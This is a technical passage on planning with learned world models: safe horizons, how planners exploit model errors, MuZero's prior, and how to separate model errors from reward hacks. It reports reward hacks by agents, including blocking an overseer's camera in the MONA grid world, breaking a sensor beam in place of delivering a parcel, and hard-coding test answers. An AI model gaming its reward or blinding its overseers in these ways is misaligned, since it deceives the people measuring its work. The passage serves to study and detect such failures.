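At $\varepsilon = 1$, a model must be a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about ten times further ahead. This is partly because a fixed tolerance gets stricter as the horizon grows. One point is 9 percent of the highest possible return at an effective horizon of 11, but only 1 percent at 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10 percent of the highest possible return, the same bound $B$ allows about 12, 112 and 1,112 steps, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the accuracy.

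The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because some models reach it exactly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it is in a room with two buttons. One button always keeps the agent in the room, and the other removes it permanently with probability 0.01. The model swaps the two buttons. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it predicts a return of 100 for the risky button, which actually earns about 50. A planner that relies on the model therefore presses the risky button and loses about half the return it could have earned, although the model's probabilities are off by only 0.01.

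The planner can also lose more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model may rate the worse policy slightly higher while the real difference is as large as $2B$, and the definition does not count this as an ε-reversal because the difference in the model is too small. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, a designer should therefore use $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the formula, which at $\delta = 0.01$ reduces the safe horizon from 11 steps to about 8.

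### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

A safe horizon protects the ranking of short-term returns, but the designer may care about the long term. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, consider both. Their agent plans with a discount factor $\gamma_p$, which may be lower than the $\gamma$ that determines its real score. Let $h_p$ and $h$ be the two effective horizons. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a model estimated from $n$ samples of every action in every state, the loss compared with the best policy is, with probability at least $1-q$, no more than

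$$(h - h_p) + 2h_p^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{q}}$$

The term $h - h_p$ is the most the agent can lose by ignoring the distant future. The other term bounds the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data and grows with the planning horizon, partly because a longer horizon increases $|\Pi|$, the number of policies that could be optimal under some dynamics. ($|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.) If $\gamma_p = 0$, only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy, barring ties. As $\gamma_p$ approaches 1, nearly every deterministic policy could be optimal, which gives the planner far more ways to fit the model's errors. This is a form of overfitting, which statisticians avoid by choosing from a smaller class of models when data are limited.

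Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, scoring every policy at $\gamma = 0.99$. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. On average, the best planning discount was well below 0.99 and rose with more data.

A similar pattern appeared in a tree search with an accurate simulator, on a benchmark called RockSample. When the search was limited to 5,000 simulated trajectories per decision, looking too far ahead lowered the score. The best depth increased at 20,000 trajectories and again at 100,000. Deeper search can therefore lower the score even with an exact simulator, because a small sample of the simulator's outcomes is itself an inaccurate model.

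The loss bound is a poor guide to how many steps ahead to plan. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calculates the bound for the same kind of random environment. The bound is lowest at $\gamma_p = 0$ with fewer than 50,000 samples per state-action pair, and at the full horizon with more than 900,000. In the paper's experiments, however, intermediate horizons were already best with a few dozen recordings.

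Cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues also tried, is more practical because it requires neither $\delta$ nor further trials in the real environment. They divided the recorded steps into three parts. For each candidate $\gamma_p$, they planned in a model built from two of the parts and scored the resulting policy at the true $\gamma$ in a model built from the third. Keeping the candidate with the best score gave losses close to those of the best fixed choice at every data size. Cross-validation can mislead when the third part is small, because a model built from few samples makes the environment look less random than it is.

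Another problem with lowering the discount factor is that it corrects the model most strongly where data are plentiful, while planners tend to exploit the actions with little data. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that lowering it gives the same best policy as mixing every prediction of the model with one fixed distribution over next states. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones and an action with 10 gets one. Rathnam and colleagues instead set the correction separately for each state and action. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) also found, in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, that the benefit of a lower discount factor depends on both the amount and the distribution of the data.

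### Using the bound in practice

The safe-horizon formula is hard to apply mainly because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions. The parcel robot's model assigns probability 1 to the robot passing through a wall that always stops it, so $\delta = 1$ and $H$ is only $1+\varepsilon$, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. On a map divided into squares, a confident prediction that is off by one square counts as completely wrong.

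Shortening the horizon would not stop this robot from planning through the wall either. With a tolerance of 0.25, its safe horizon is 1.25 steps, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.2$. At that discount, the plan through the wall has a predicted return of 0.008 and the legitimate route has a predicted return of almost zero, so the planner still chooses the wall. The theorem's guarantee holds only because the discounting makes both returns tiny. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) replaces the single limit with a learned estimate of how model errors accumulate around each state, and plans further ahead where the errors are small.

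Measuring $\delta$ is rarely possible. If an outcome never occurs in $n$ trials, its true probability could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a missed outcome with a probability of 0.01 therefore takes about 300 trials of that action in that state, and ruling out one with a probability of 0.0001 takes about 30,000. This is feasible when there are ten states, but not when each state is a camera image. The average prediction error on recorded data can't replace these trials, because it doesn't measure the error in the worst state.

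Even when $\delta$ is known, the bound can be far too cautious. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares it with actual reversals in a three-state example at $\gamma = 0.9$. For one pair of models with $\delta = 0.81$, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79. For another with $\delta = 0.64$, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. The simpler rule allowed reversals of 81 and 64, which are impossible because no policy in this example can earn more than 10. The theorems also cover only problems with finitely many states and actions in which the agent fully observes the state, so they do not formally apply to a robot that moves continuously and sees through a camera.

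Even if a reversal exists, a planner may never find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which an optimiser is unlikely to discover. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy worse than some starting policy, such as typical human driving. This definition is closer to what a builder needs to know, but there is still reason for caution, because planners find overrated policies far more often than chance would, as the previous section showed.

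Builders can also find a good horizon by testing several. *HaM-World* (2026) plans with CEM in a learned model and replans from a real observation after every step. The best plan length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four of its control tasks. Compared with the usual setting of 6 steps, planning 20 steps ahead raised the return on cartpole but lowered it by 8.8 to 85.8 percent on the other three tasks. These lengths are search depths, not effective horizons, so the results show a similar trade-off but don't test the formula. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines how much return is lost by using a short horizon when the model is accurate, which depends on the task's rewards and transitions.

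### Reward hacks within a short horizon

A short horizon can prevent a reward hack that takes many steps to set up. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a block go in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera. Agents did not learn this when they were trained to look only one step ahead, with an overseer's estimate of each action's future usefulness added to the reward. For the same reason, a short search kept the boat described in the second section on the course.

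Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. A hack that takes fewer steps than the honest solution is also a problem. The parcel robot can break the light beam in 5 steps, but the honest route takes 7, so a planner that looks 6 steps ahead can find the trick but not the route. Lowering the discount factor increases the trick's relative advantage. Its return is 1.2 times that of the honest route at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 4 times at $\gamma = 0.5$.

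The safe-horizon formula does not account for this, because it applies only when the reward is correct. The robot still breaks the beam when the rules are exact, even though $\delta$ is then zero and the formula gives an infinite safe horizon.

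## The same search with exact rules and with a learned model

Researchers can find out how much harm a learned model does by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the simulator. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, suits this comparison because it runs almost the same tree search with a network in place of the rules. In Go, it played as well as AlphaZero did with exact rules. In later experiments on simpler tasks, however, the same kind of model failed when the search treated all actions equally. The difference is largely due to the policy prior, the network's guess at good moves, which keeps the search near behaviour that the model has data on.

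### A network in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules to compute the next position, to list the legal moves and to end the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave all three jobs to a network with three parts:

1. The representation function $h$ turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state, $s^0$.
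2. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
3. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the value: $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

Before each move, MuZero computes $s^0$ from what it really observes and grows a search tree from there. It chooses among moves by AlphaZero's rule, which adds to each move's average result a bonus that depends on the prior. When the search tries a new move, $g$ computes one more hidden state and $f$ evaluates it. If this state lies $l$ steps below the root, the result that goes into the averages at the root is

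$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

A network predicts every reward and value in this sum. In AlphaZero, the network predicts only the last term, and only if the line of play stops before the end of the game.

MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, where it has the real position. Deeper in the tree, the search can play illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on training to keep this harmless. Illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so the network learns to give them almost no probability. It also learns to keep predicting the final result once a game is over.

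For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes the hidden state at its start, and feeds the actions that were really played into $g$ for $K = 5$ steps. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The predicted reward $r$ should match the real reward $u$. As in AlphaZero, the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ should match the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and in board games the value $v$ should match the final result $z$. Atari games can last half an hour, so for them $z$ is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's value estimate for what follows.

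### Value equivalence

This loss does not compare the hidden state with a picture of the board, so the hidden state may leave out anything that does not help to predict rewards, values and moves. Researchers call a model value equivalent if it predicts the right returns, even if it gets other things wrong or leaves them out.

The strict definition in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) requires the model to give every policy in a particular set its true value from every state, so the model gap is zero for all of them. Planning is certain to find the best policy only if the set includes every deterministic policy. MuZero's data come from policies that the agent has already followed, so training does little to make the model accurate for other policies. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style learning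 with provable guarantees, but for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, which are far simpler than Go or Atari.

Leaving out details such as scenery means the network has much less to predict, but it also makes a reward hack harder to see. For the parcel robot from the first section, a value-equivalent model has to predict when something breaks the light beam, but not whether the parcel is there. An engineer who turned the model's predicted states back into pictures might therefore be unable to tell the sensor trick from a delivery.

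MuZero does lose such details in practice. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a separate network to turn MuZero's hidden states into images. In a maze game called Chaser, the images showed the player's character in the right place at the current step but not five predicted steps later. Position matters in a maze, so the model had also lost information that the task needed. When the researchers trained MuZero to also predict its own future hidden states, its average score on new levels of 16 such games rose from 0.50 to 0.64, where 1 is the maximum.

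### Go, Atari and larger searches

In the 2019 comparison, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaZero and MuZero the same thinking time in Go. Both had trained with 800 simulated lines per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. MuZero matched AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, where its searches were about a hundred times larger than in training. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each program also had its own value and policy networks. Still, if the learned model made serious errors in positions close to good play, MuZero should have fallen behind as the searches grew.

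Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. That may be right, but the agent also played well with a single simulation, which means taking the policy network's first choice. If the policy network already plays nearly as well as the search can, scores would level off even with a perfect model.

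Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested where the search helps, using eight tasks that included Atari games, 9×9 Go and simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 47. Using the full search only to compute training targets raised the median to 69, and using it only to choose actions during training gave 67. They conclude that search helps mainly while the agent is learning. They also found that searching just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. A high score from an agent that searches so shallowly is weak evidence that its model is accurate many steps ahead.

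To study what happens in larger trees, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, along with a network that decodes hidden states into images. The decoded boards stayed recognisable for many steps but were blurry after 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, losing small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

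In one Gomoku tree, the search placed a stone on an occupied point. In another line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The predicted value still correctly favoured Black, and values generally remained accurate for about ten steps after a game ended. Value equivalence works as intended here, because the model predicts the right value even though the position is impossible.

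Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move:

| Game | Effect of more simulations |
|---|---|
| 9×9 Go, Gomoku | Play keeps improving |
| Pong | No change, since the agent already plays almost perfectly |
| Breakout, Ms. Pacman | Scores fall after thousands of simulations |

The Atari scores fell further here than in the 2019 experiments, possibly because Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks and trained them for less time. To explain the Go result, they measured how value errors average out. In Go the model overrated some positions and underrated others, so the average over a line of 15 or 30 positions was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong the errors all went in the same direction, and averaging did not reduce them. They argue on theoretical grounds that search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error for each move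 tends to zero, a condition that model exploitation violates.

### Search without a prior

He and colleagues examined MuZero's model separately from the networks that guide the search. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, as MuZero's design assumes. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real task gave.

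When the model evaluated the agent's own policy, which had collected its training data, it was nearly perfect one or two steps ahead. Its error grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which it had trained.

The researchers next ranked every possible action sequence by how likely the agent was to choose it, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The model's error increased as sequences became less likely. This pattern became clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

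Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would try, so He and colleagues also saved each agent at several points in training and used its earlier models to evaluate its later, better policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large. If a model does not rate a better policy higher, the search cannot find that policy, however long it runs. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where they could compare only five steps.

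Finally, they planned with the model, replacing the value network with random rollouts inside it so that only the model's own predictions counted. They ran the same tree search in four versions, pairing either the learned or the true model with either the agent's policy prior or a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. They call search with the uniform prior "free search".

| Task | Free search, learned model | Prior-guided search, learned model |
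|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works partly, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy prior alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy prior alone |

Search without the prior worked with the true model, so the search procedure was not the problem. Even with the prior, planning improved on the agent's policy much less in the learned model than in the true one. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior also hurt performance more with the learned model. Extra simulations made up for this loss only slowly, though they should have closed the gap if the prior only saved time.

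To look for other effects of the prior, He and colleagues measured the model's errors along the paths that the search followed in Cart Pole. When the prior guided the search, it stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and the model's errors were smaller than with a uniform prior.

They suspect that MuZero plays well partly because learning a model helps its networks represent the task, and not only because searching with the model finds improvements. Anand and colleagues have evidence for this. An agent without a model scored 0.36 on their new game levels. Training it to predict several steps ahead as MuZero does, but without planning, raised the score to 0.45, nearly two thirds of the way to MuZero's 0.50.

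### How strongly the prior restrains the search

The prior's effect has a precise form. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the shares of visits in this kind of search approximate the solution of an optimisation problem, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes as

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\;\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{C}{\sqrt N}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,y)$$

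Here $y$ is a set of visit shares that add up to 1, $Q(a)$ is the predicted value of action $a$, $P$ is the prior, $N$ is the number of simulations, and $C$ is the constant that sets the size of the bonus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,y)$ is zero when the shares equal the prior and grows as they move away from it. The search maximises predicted value minus a penalty for behaviour that is unusual under the prior, and this penalty shrinks as $N$ grows. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) uses the same formulation to design new search rules.

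The solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{C}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose there are two moves. The prior gives the familiar one 99 percent, and the model correctly values it at 0.5. The prior gives the unfamiliar one 1 percent, and the model values it at 0.6, although it really loses. With $C = 1.25$, MuZero's starting value, the unfamiliar move gets these shares:

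| Simulations | 50 | 100 | 800 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits to the overrated move | 2% | 4% | 57% | 88% |

With 50 simulations, the number MuZero uses in Atari, the prior almost entirely prevents the mistake, but with 800, the number it uses in board games, the search visits the overrated move most often. An agent can therefore look robust in tests and then start exploiting its model when given more computing time, even if the model and the prior stay the same. This may partly explain why the Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell in very large searches, though Guei and colleagues attribute the fall to accumulating value errors and did not test the prior's role.

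The prior is also only an indirect estimate of the model's uncertainty. It measures how often the agent would choose an action, and the model tends to have more data on actions the agent chooses often. But a common action can still lead to a state that the model predicts badly.

### Robots planned without a prior

MuZero's prior makes it hard to tell how well a learned model would work by itself. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) used a planner without a prior, a version of the cross-entropy method, on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. They tuned the planner on the suite's own simulator, which is exact for these tasks, and kept its settings fixed when they replaced the simulator with learned models. The models were trained on 500 episodes per task, recorded at different stages of another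 agent's training, so the behaviour ranged from random to expert.

On four of the tasks, planning with the learned models scored nearly as well as planning with the exact simulator. The scores below are for a two-legged walker, where the maximum is 1,000. Each learned model is a group of networks trained on data from the same task. The networks are either deterministic, predicting a single next state, or stochastic, predicting a range of possible next states.

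| Walker task | Exact simulator | Deterministic networks | Stochastic networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 968 | 898 | 690 |
| Walk | 921 | 869 | 750 |
| Run | 590 | 465 | 158 |

The fifth task was to get a humanoid to stand up, and every learned model failed. The planner found actions that made the humanoid float in mid-air inside the model, and it overestimated the reward at almost every step. It also often overestimated the reward on the other tasks, but usually not by much. It rarely overestimated the reward when it planned with the exact simulator.

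In a task called ball in cup, where a cup must catch a ball on a string, search found an error that ordinary testing missed. When Lutter and colleagues fed recorded actions into the learned model, the ball bounced off the cup as it should, but when they used the model for planning, the planner found actions that sent the ball through the bottom of the cup. They conclude that the model had learned the collision, but that the planner could exploit small errors near such an abrupt change in motion.

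Learned models seem to do better in these results than in the free-search results for MuZero, but the planning was also much lighter. At each decision the planner sampled 200 to 500 action sequences in a single round, looked ahead at most 1.25 seconds, and replanned from the real state 50 or 100 times a second. The training data also included both good and bad behaviour. When the researchers made the planner replan less often, the stochastic models did much worse on the walker and ball-in-cup tasks, but the deterministic ones did not.

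### A loss that rewards false certainty

MuZero's original model is deterministic. If engineers make it stochastic so that it can represent chance events, the usual loss itself creates errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, and a small example shows how.

Suppose a move really wins 60 percent of the time, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Training samples one outcome from the model, compares its value with that of one real outcome, and squares the difference. If the model predicts a win with probability $p$, the average penalty is

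$$0.4\,p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.2\,p$$

The correct model, which predicts a win with probability $p = 0.6$, has a loss of 0.48. A model that always predicts a win has a loss of 0.40, so training selects it. The same happens with a move that wins 80 percent of the time, so a planner using that model would value both moves at 1 and could not rank them. More data would not help, because the false model would still have the lower loss.

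Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, which they can estimate by sampling the model several times. In the example, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the corrected loss is $(p-0.6)^2 + 0.24$, which is lowest when $p$ equals the true probability, 0.6. A deterministic model avoids the problem by predicting a single in-between state with a value of 0.6. The researchers prove that such a model exists for one-step predictions under mild continuity conditions, although training may not find it.

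MuZero also trains its value function with the same loss, which causes a second problem. If the model samples a win where the real game ended in defeat, training lowers the value of the winning state. This happens even when the stochastic model is perfect, and subtracting the variance does not fully fix it. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately.

They tested the correction on seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid and made less difference on the dog. On the dog, stochastic models also beat deterministic ones, even though the simulator has no randomness. The researchers point to earlier findings that randomness makes model errors harder to exploit. The same effect helped the Doom agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment.

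### What the prior does to reward hacks

In a single search, the prior gives little probability to a reward hack the agent has never performed, as it does to any other unusual plan. The learned model also has no data on the hack, so the search might not predict the reward even if it tried the right actions. An exact simulator returns the correct proxy reward for every legal sequence of actions, including those no agent has ever tried. A planner with exact rules can therefore discover a hack entirely in simulation, whereas MuZero will usually have to find it by chance during real play. AlphaZero also has a prior, but it only directs the search effort. Flattening it would make the search less efficient but would not expose the planner to false positions, because its rules are exact.

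The same restraint also limits behaviour that designers want. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must do many things right before earning any points, MuZero scored 0 and human testers averaged 4,753. The prior is only part of the cause, since many agents without a learned model also struggle when rewards are rare. But a model whose training data for a game contains no rewards has no basis for predicting where one might be.

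Training steers the prior away from model errors and towards reward hacks. When MuZero acts on a model error, the real game returns less than the model predicted. That result enters the training data and lowers the value of the move, so the search visits it less, and the prior, which imitates the search, gives it a lower probability. When MuZero finds a reward hack, the real game gives the reward, so the search visits the hack more often and the model becomes more accurate about it with every repetition. The prior, which had made the hack hard to find, learns to favour it, and this makes the hack hard to give up. For example, if the parcel robot once breaks the light beam with its arm by accident, training will reinforce the movement as readily as it would a delivery.

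Strong play therefore shows that the model is good enough near the agent's usual behaviour, with the prior and the amount of search used in the test. It does not prove that the model would withstand unrestricted optimisation, because a larger search, a flatter prior or a different planner can each lead the agent to situations where nobody has tested the model.

With exact rules, an engineer who discovers a hack can correct the reward function and search again in the same simulator. With a value-equivalent model, the engineer is left with a prior that favours the hack and a model that may lack information irrelevant to the old reward. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, where it succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. On new tasks for the same arm, with different reward functions and no further training, it succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. With 45 training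 tasks, it succeeded 77.2 percent of the time on those tasks and 17.7 percent on new ones. They suggest that the model may have overemphasised features that mattered only for the old tasks, but the agent also had no way of knowing the new rewards in advance, so the test can't show how much of the drop was due to the model.

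## Telling a model error from a reward error

To find out why a simulated score is suspiciously high, an engineer can measure the same policy three times:

1. Run it in the simulator and add up the proxy reward.
2. Run it in the real environment and add up the same proxy reward.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the reward to judge those real runs by the intended objective.

A policy can exploit the model, hack the reward, or do both. A lower proxy reward in the real environment than in the simulator points to model exploitation, and the difference is the model gap from the first section. If the proxy reward stays high in the real environment but the judge finds that the policy didn't complete the task, the policy is hacking the reward.

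A model gap alone doesn't prove that the planner's search selected for an error, because a simulator can overestimate every policy's score. The engineer can check by measuring a simple hand-written policy the same way. Suppose the optimised policy's score falls by 20 points. If the hand-written policy's score also falls by 20, the simulator is too easy in general. If it falls by only 2, the search probably accounts for most of the difference.

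The judge needs evidence that is hard for the agent to manipulate. The robot claw that hovered between the camera and the object fooled people because they saw it from only one angle.

### A case with invented numbers

Suppose the parcel robot from the first section has a new policy, and its engineers count how often it succeeds. The numbers here are invented.

| Measurement | Runs | Successes | Rate |
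|---|---|---|---|
| Light beam registers an arrival, simulator | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Light beam registers an arrival, real building | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Person finds the parcel delivered, real building | the same 50 | 20 | 40% |

The model gap is 22 points and the reward gap is 30. With only 50 real runs, both figures are uncertain. The 95 percent margin for the model gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{1000}+\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

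so the gap is probably between 9 and 35 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the real runs, and more simulation would not reduce it. For the reward gap, the engineers can compare the two verdicts on each run. If the beam registered every genuine delivery, it also registered 15 arrivals without a parcel, which gives 30 points with a margin of 13. Both gaps are therefore real, and repairing only the model or only the reward would leave a serious fault.

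Ten real runs would have been too few to detect a moderate gap. A policy that succeeds 92 percent of the time will succeed in eight or fewer of ten runs almost one time in five. Rare hacks are also easy to miss, since one that occurs in 2 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 50 runs.

Averages can hide errors that cancel, so it helps to start each simulated run from the same situation as a real one and compare them in pairs. *DreamTrue* (2026) does this for Ctrl-World, a video model of robot arms, using a physics simulator in place of reality. Over 240 runs, the video model's success rate was only 5.4 percentage points too high, but it predicted success in 26 runs that failed in the physics simulator. These figures imply that it also predicted failure in about 13 runs that succeeded, which cancelled half of the false successes in the average.

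The gap between one policy's success rate in a learned model and its success rate on real robots can't be used to correct another policy's score. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested a robot policy at four stages of training on opening and closing drawers. The paper's own video model, the most accurate of five, overestimated the success rate of the least trained policy (13.9 percent, against 0 percent on real robots) and underestimated that of the fully trained one (69.4 percent, against 87.1 percent).

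### Checks before any real trial

Four cheaper checks can find many model errors without a real trial.

The engineer can replay the plan in a second model, trained separately. Suppose the plan would really earn $J$, and model $k$ predicts

$$\hat J_k = J + b + u_k$$

where $b$ is an error that both models share and $u_k$ is model $k$'s own error. The planner searched in model 1, so it tends to pick plans with a large $u_1$. It never saw model 2, so $u_2$ has no such bias. The score therefore tends to drop in the second model, by $u_1 - u_2$. But $b$ cancels out of this difference, so the replay can't detect it. If a plan is worth 50, the shared error is 20 and model 1's own error is 15, model 1 predicts 85 and a second model with no error of its own predicts 70. An engineer who trusts the 70 is still 20 points too high.

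Shared errors are common because models often learn from the same data. In the Wall navigation task, the recordings were inconsistent about how far an action moved the agent, so networks trained on them could all have learned the same mistake. Training the second model on different recordings makes its predictions more likely to differ from the first model's.

Ensemble disagreement shows where in the plan the trouble lies. The engineer feeds every state and action in the plan to $K$ models and measures how far their predictions spread around the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

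$$D_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \hat s^{(k)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert$$

If $D_t$ is much larger at one step than on ordinary recordings, the models' predictions there are probably unreliable. A low $D_t$ is only weak evidence that the predictions are correct, because models that make the same mistake also agree. $D_t$ can also be high without any model error if each model samples a random outcome, since two correct models of a coin toss will often produce different results.

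Someone can also look through the rollouts for impossible events, such as a parcel passing through a wall or an object vanishing, and a program can search for some of these. Of the four checks, only this one can also reveal a reward hack, because a person watching the rollout might notice the robot's arm in the light beam. It misses errors that look plausible. For example, *BridgeV2W* (2026) reports generated videos that show successful grasps when the real robot failed. It also doesn't work on a model like MuZero, whose hidden states aren't pictures.

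Finally, the engineer can repeat the planning with ten and then a hundred times as much search, and score each plan in both models. If the score keeps rising in the planner's own model but levels off or falls in the other, the extra search is probably finding model errors. If it rises in both, the plans may be getting better, but a reward hack or an error shared by both models would produce the same result. The gap between the two scores also stays constant when an error favours every plan equally, as when the simulated Doom monsters never fired.

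### When the reward also comes from a network

The three measurements assume that the proxy reward can be read from a sensor in the real environment, such as a light beam. Many learned simulators have no such sensor. They generate video, and a second network classifies the video as a success or a failure. A false success can then arise because the video shows something that would not happen in the real environment, or because the network misclassifies a video of a failure.

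Running the same reward network on footage of real runs separates the two. A person should judge both kinds of footage as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the success rates are these:

| Who judges | Generated footage | Real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network | 90% | 60% |
| Person | 75% | 50% |

The reward network scores the real footage 30 points lower than the generated footage, which is the model gap. It scores the real footage 10 points higher than the person does, which is the reward gap. By the person's count, the success rate is 25 points higher in the generated videos than in the real footage, which explains most of the model gap. The other 5 points arise because the network overrates generated footage by 15 points and real footage by only 10, perhaps because its training pictures did not include the blurs and distortions of generated video.

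Two projects test the simulator and its reward predictions separately. *WorldGym* (2025) compares generated videos with real ones of the same actions, then tests its reward model on recorded videos whose outcomes are known. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) separately reports how often the generated outcome and the predicted reward match the true outcome.

A reward network can be accurate on recorded videos and still be unsafe to optimise against. In *GroundedDream* (2026), such a network judged 468 of 500 held-out simulator videos correctly and overstated the success rate by only 3.2 points. The published counts imply that it marked 24 of the 224 failures, or 11 percent, as successes. A policy that learned to fail in those ways could be marked successful far more than 11 percent of the time without ever succeeding. The project counts its final successes by running the policy in the simulator or on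 the robot, so this error can't inflate the reported results.

### Simulated users

Developers of AI assistants and customer-service agents increasingly train and test them on conversations with a language model that plays the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that the user is then the environment's transition function. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and the user's response produces the next state. If the simulated user responds differently from a person, that is a model error, like a simulated wall that a robot can pass through.

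Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) come close to making all three measurements in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps airline and retail customers and the reward depends on an automatic check of the final database. The same agent served customers played by 31 language models and then by 451 people. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, a model gap of up to 14 points.

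The simulated customers made the job easier by volunteering details and rarely objecting to mistakes. For example, only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. Four models trained to imitate users or people gave success rates below 63.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role, so a harsher simulator isn't necessarily more realistic.

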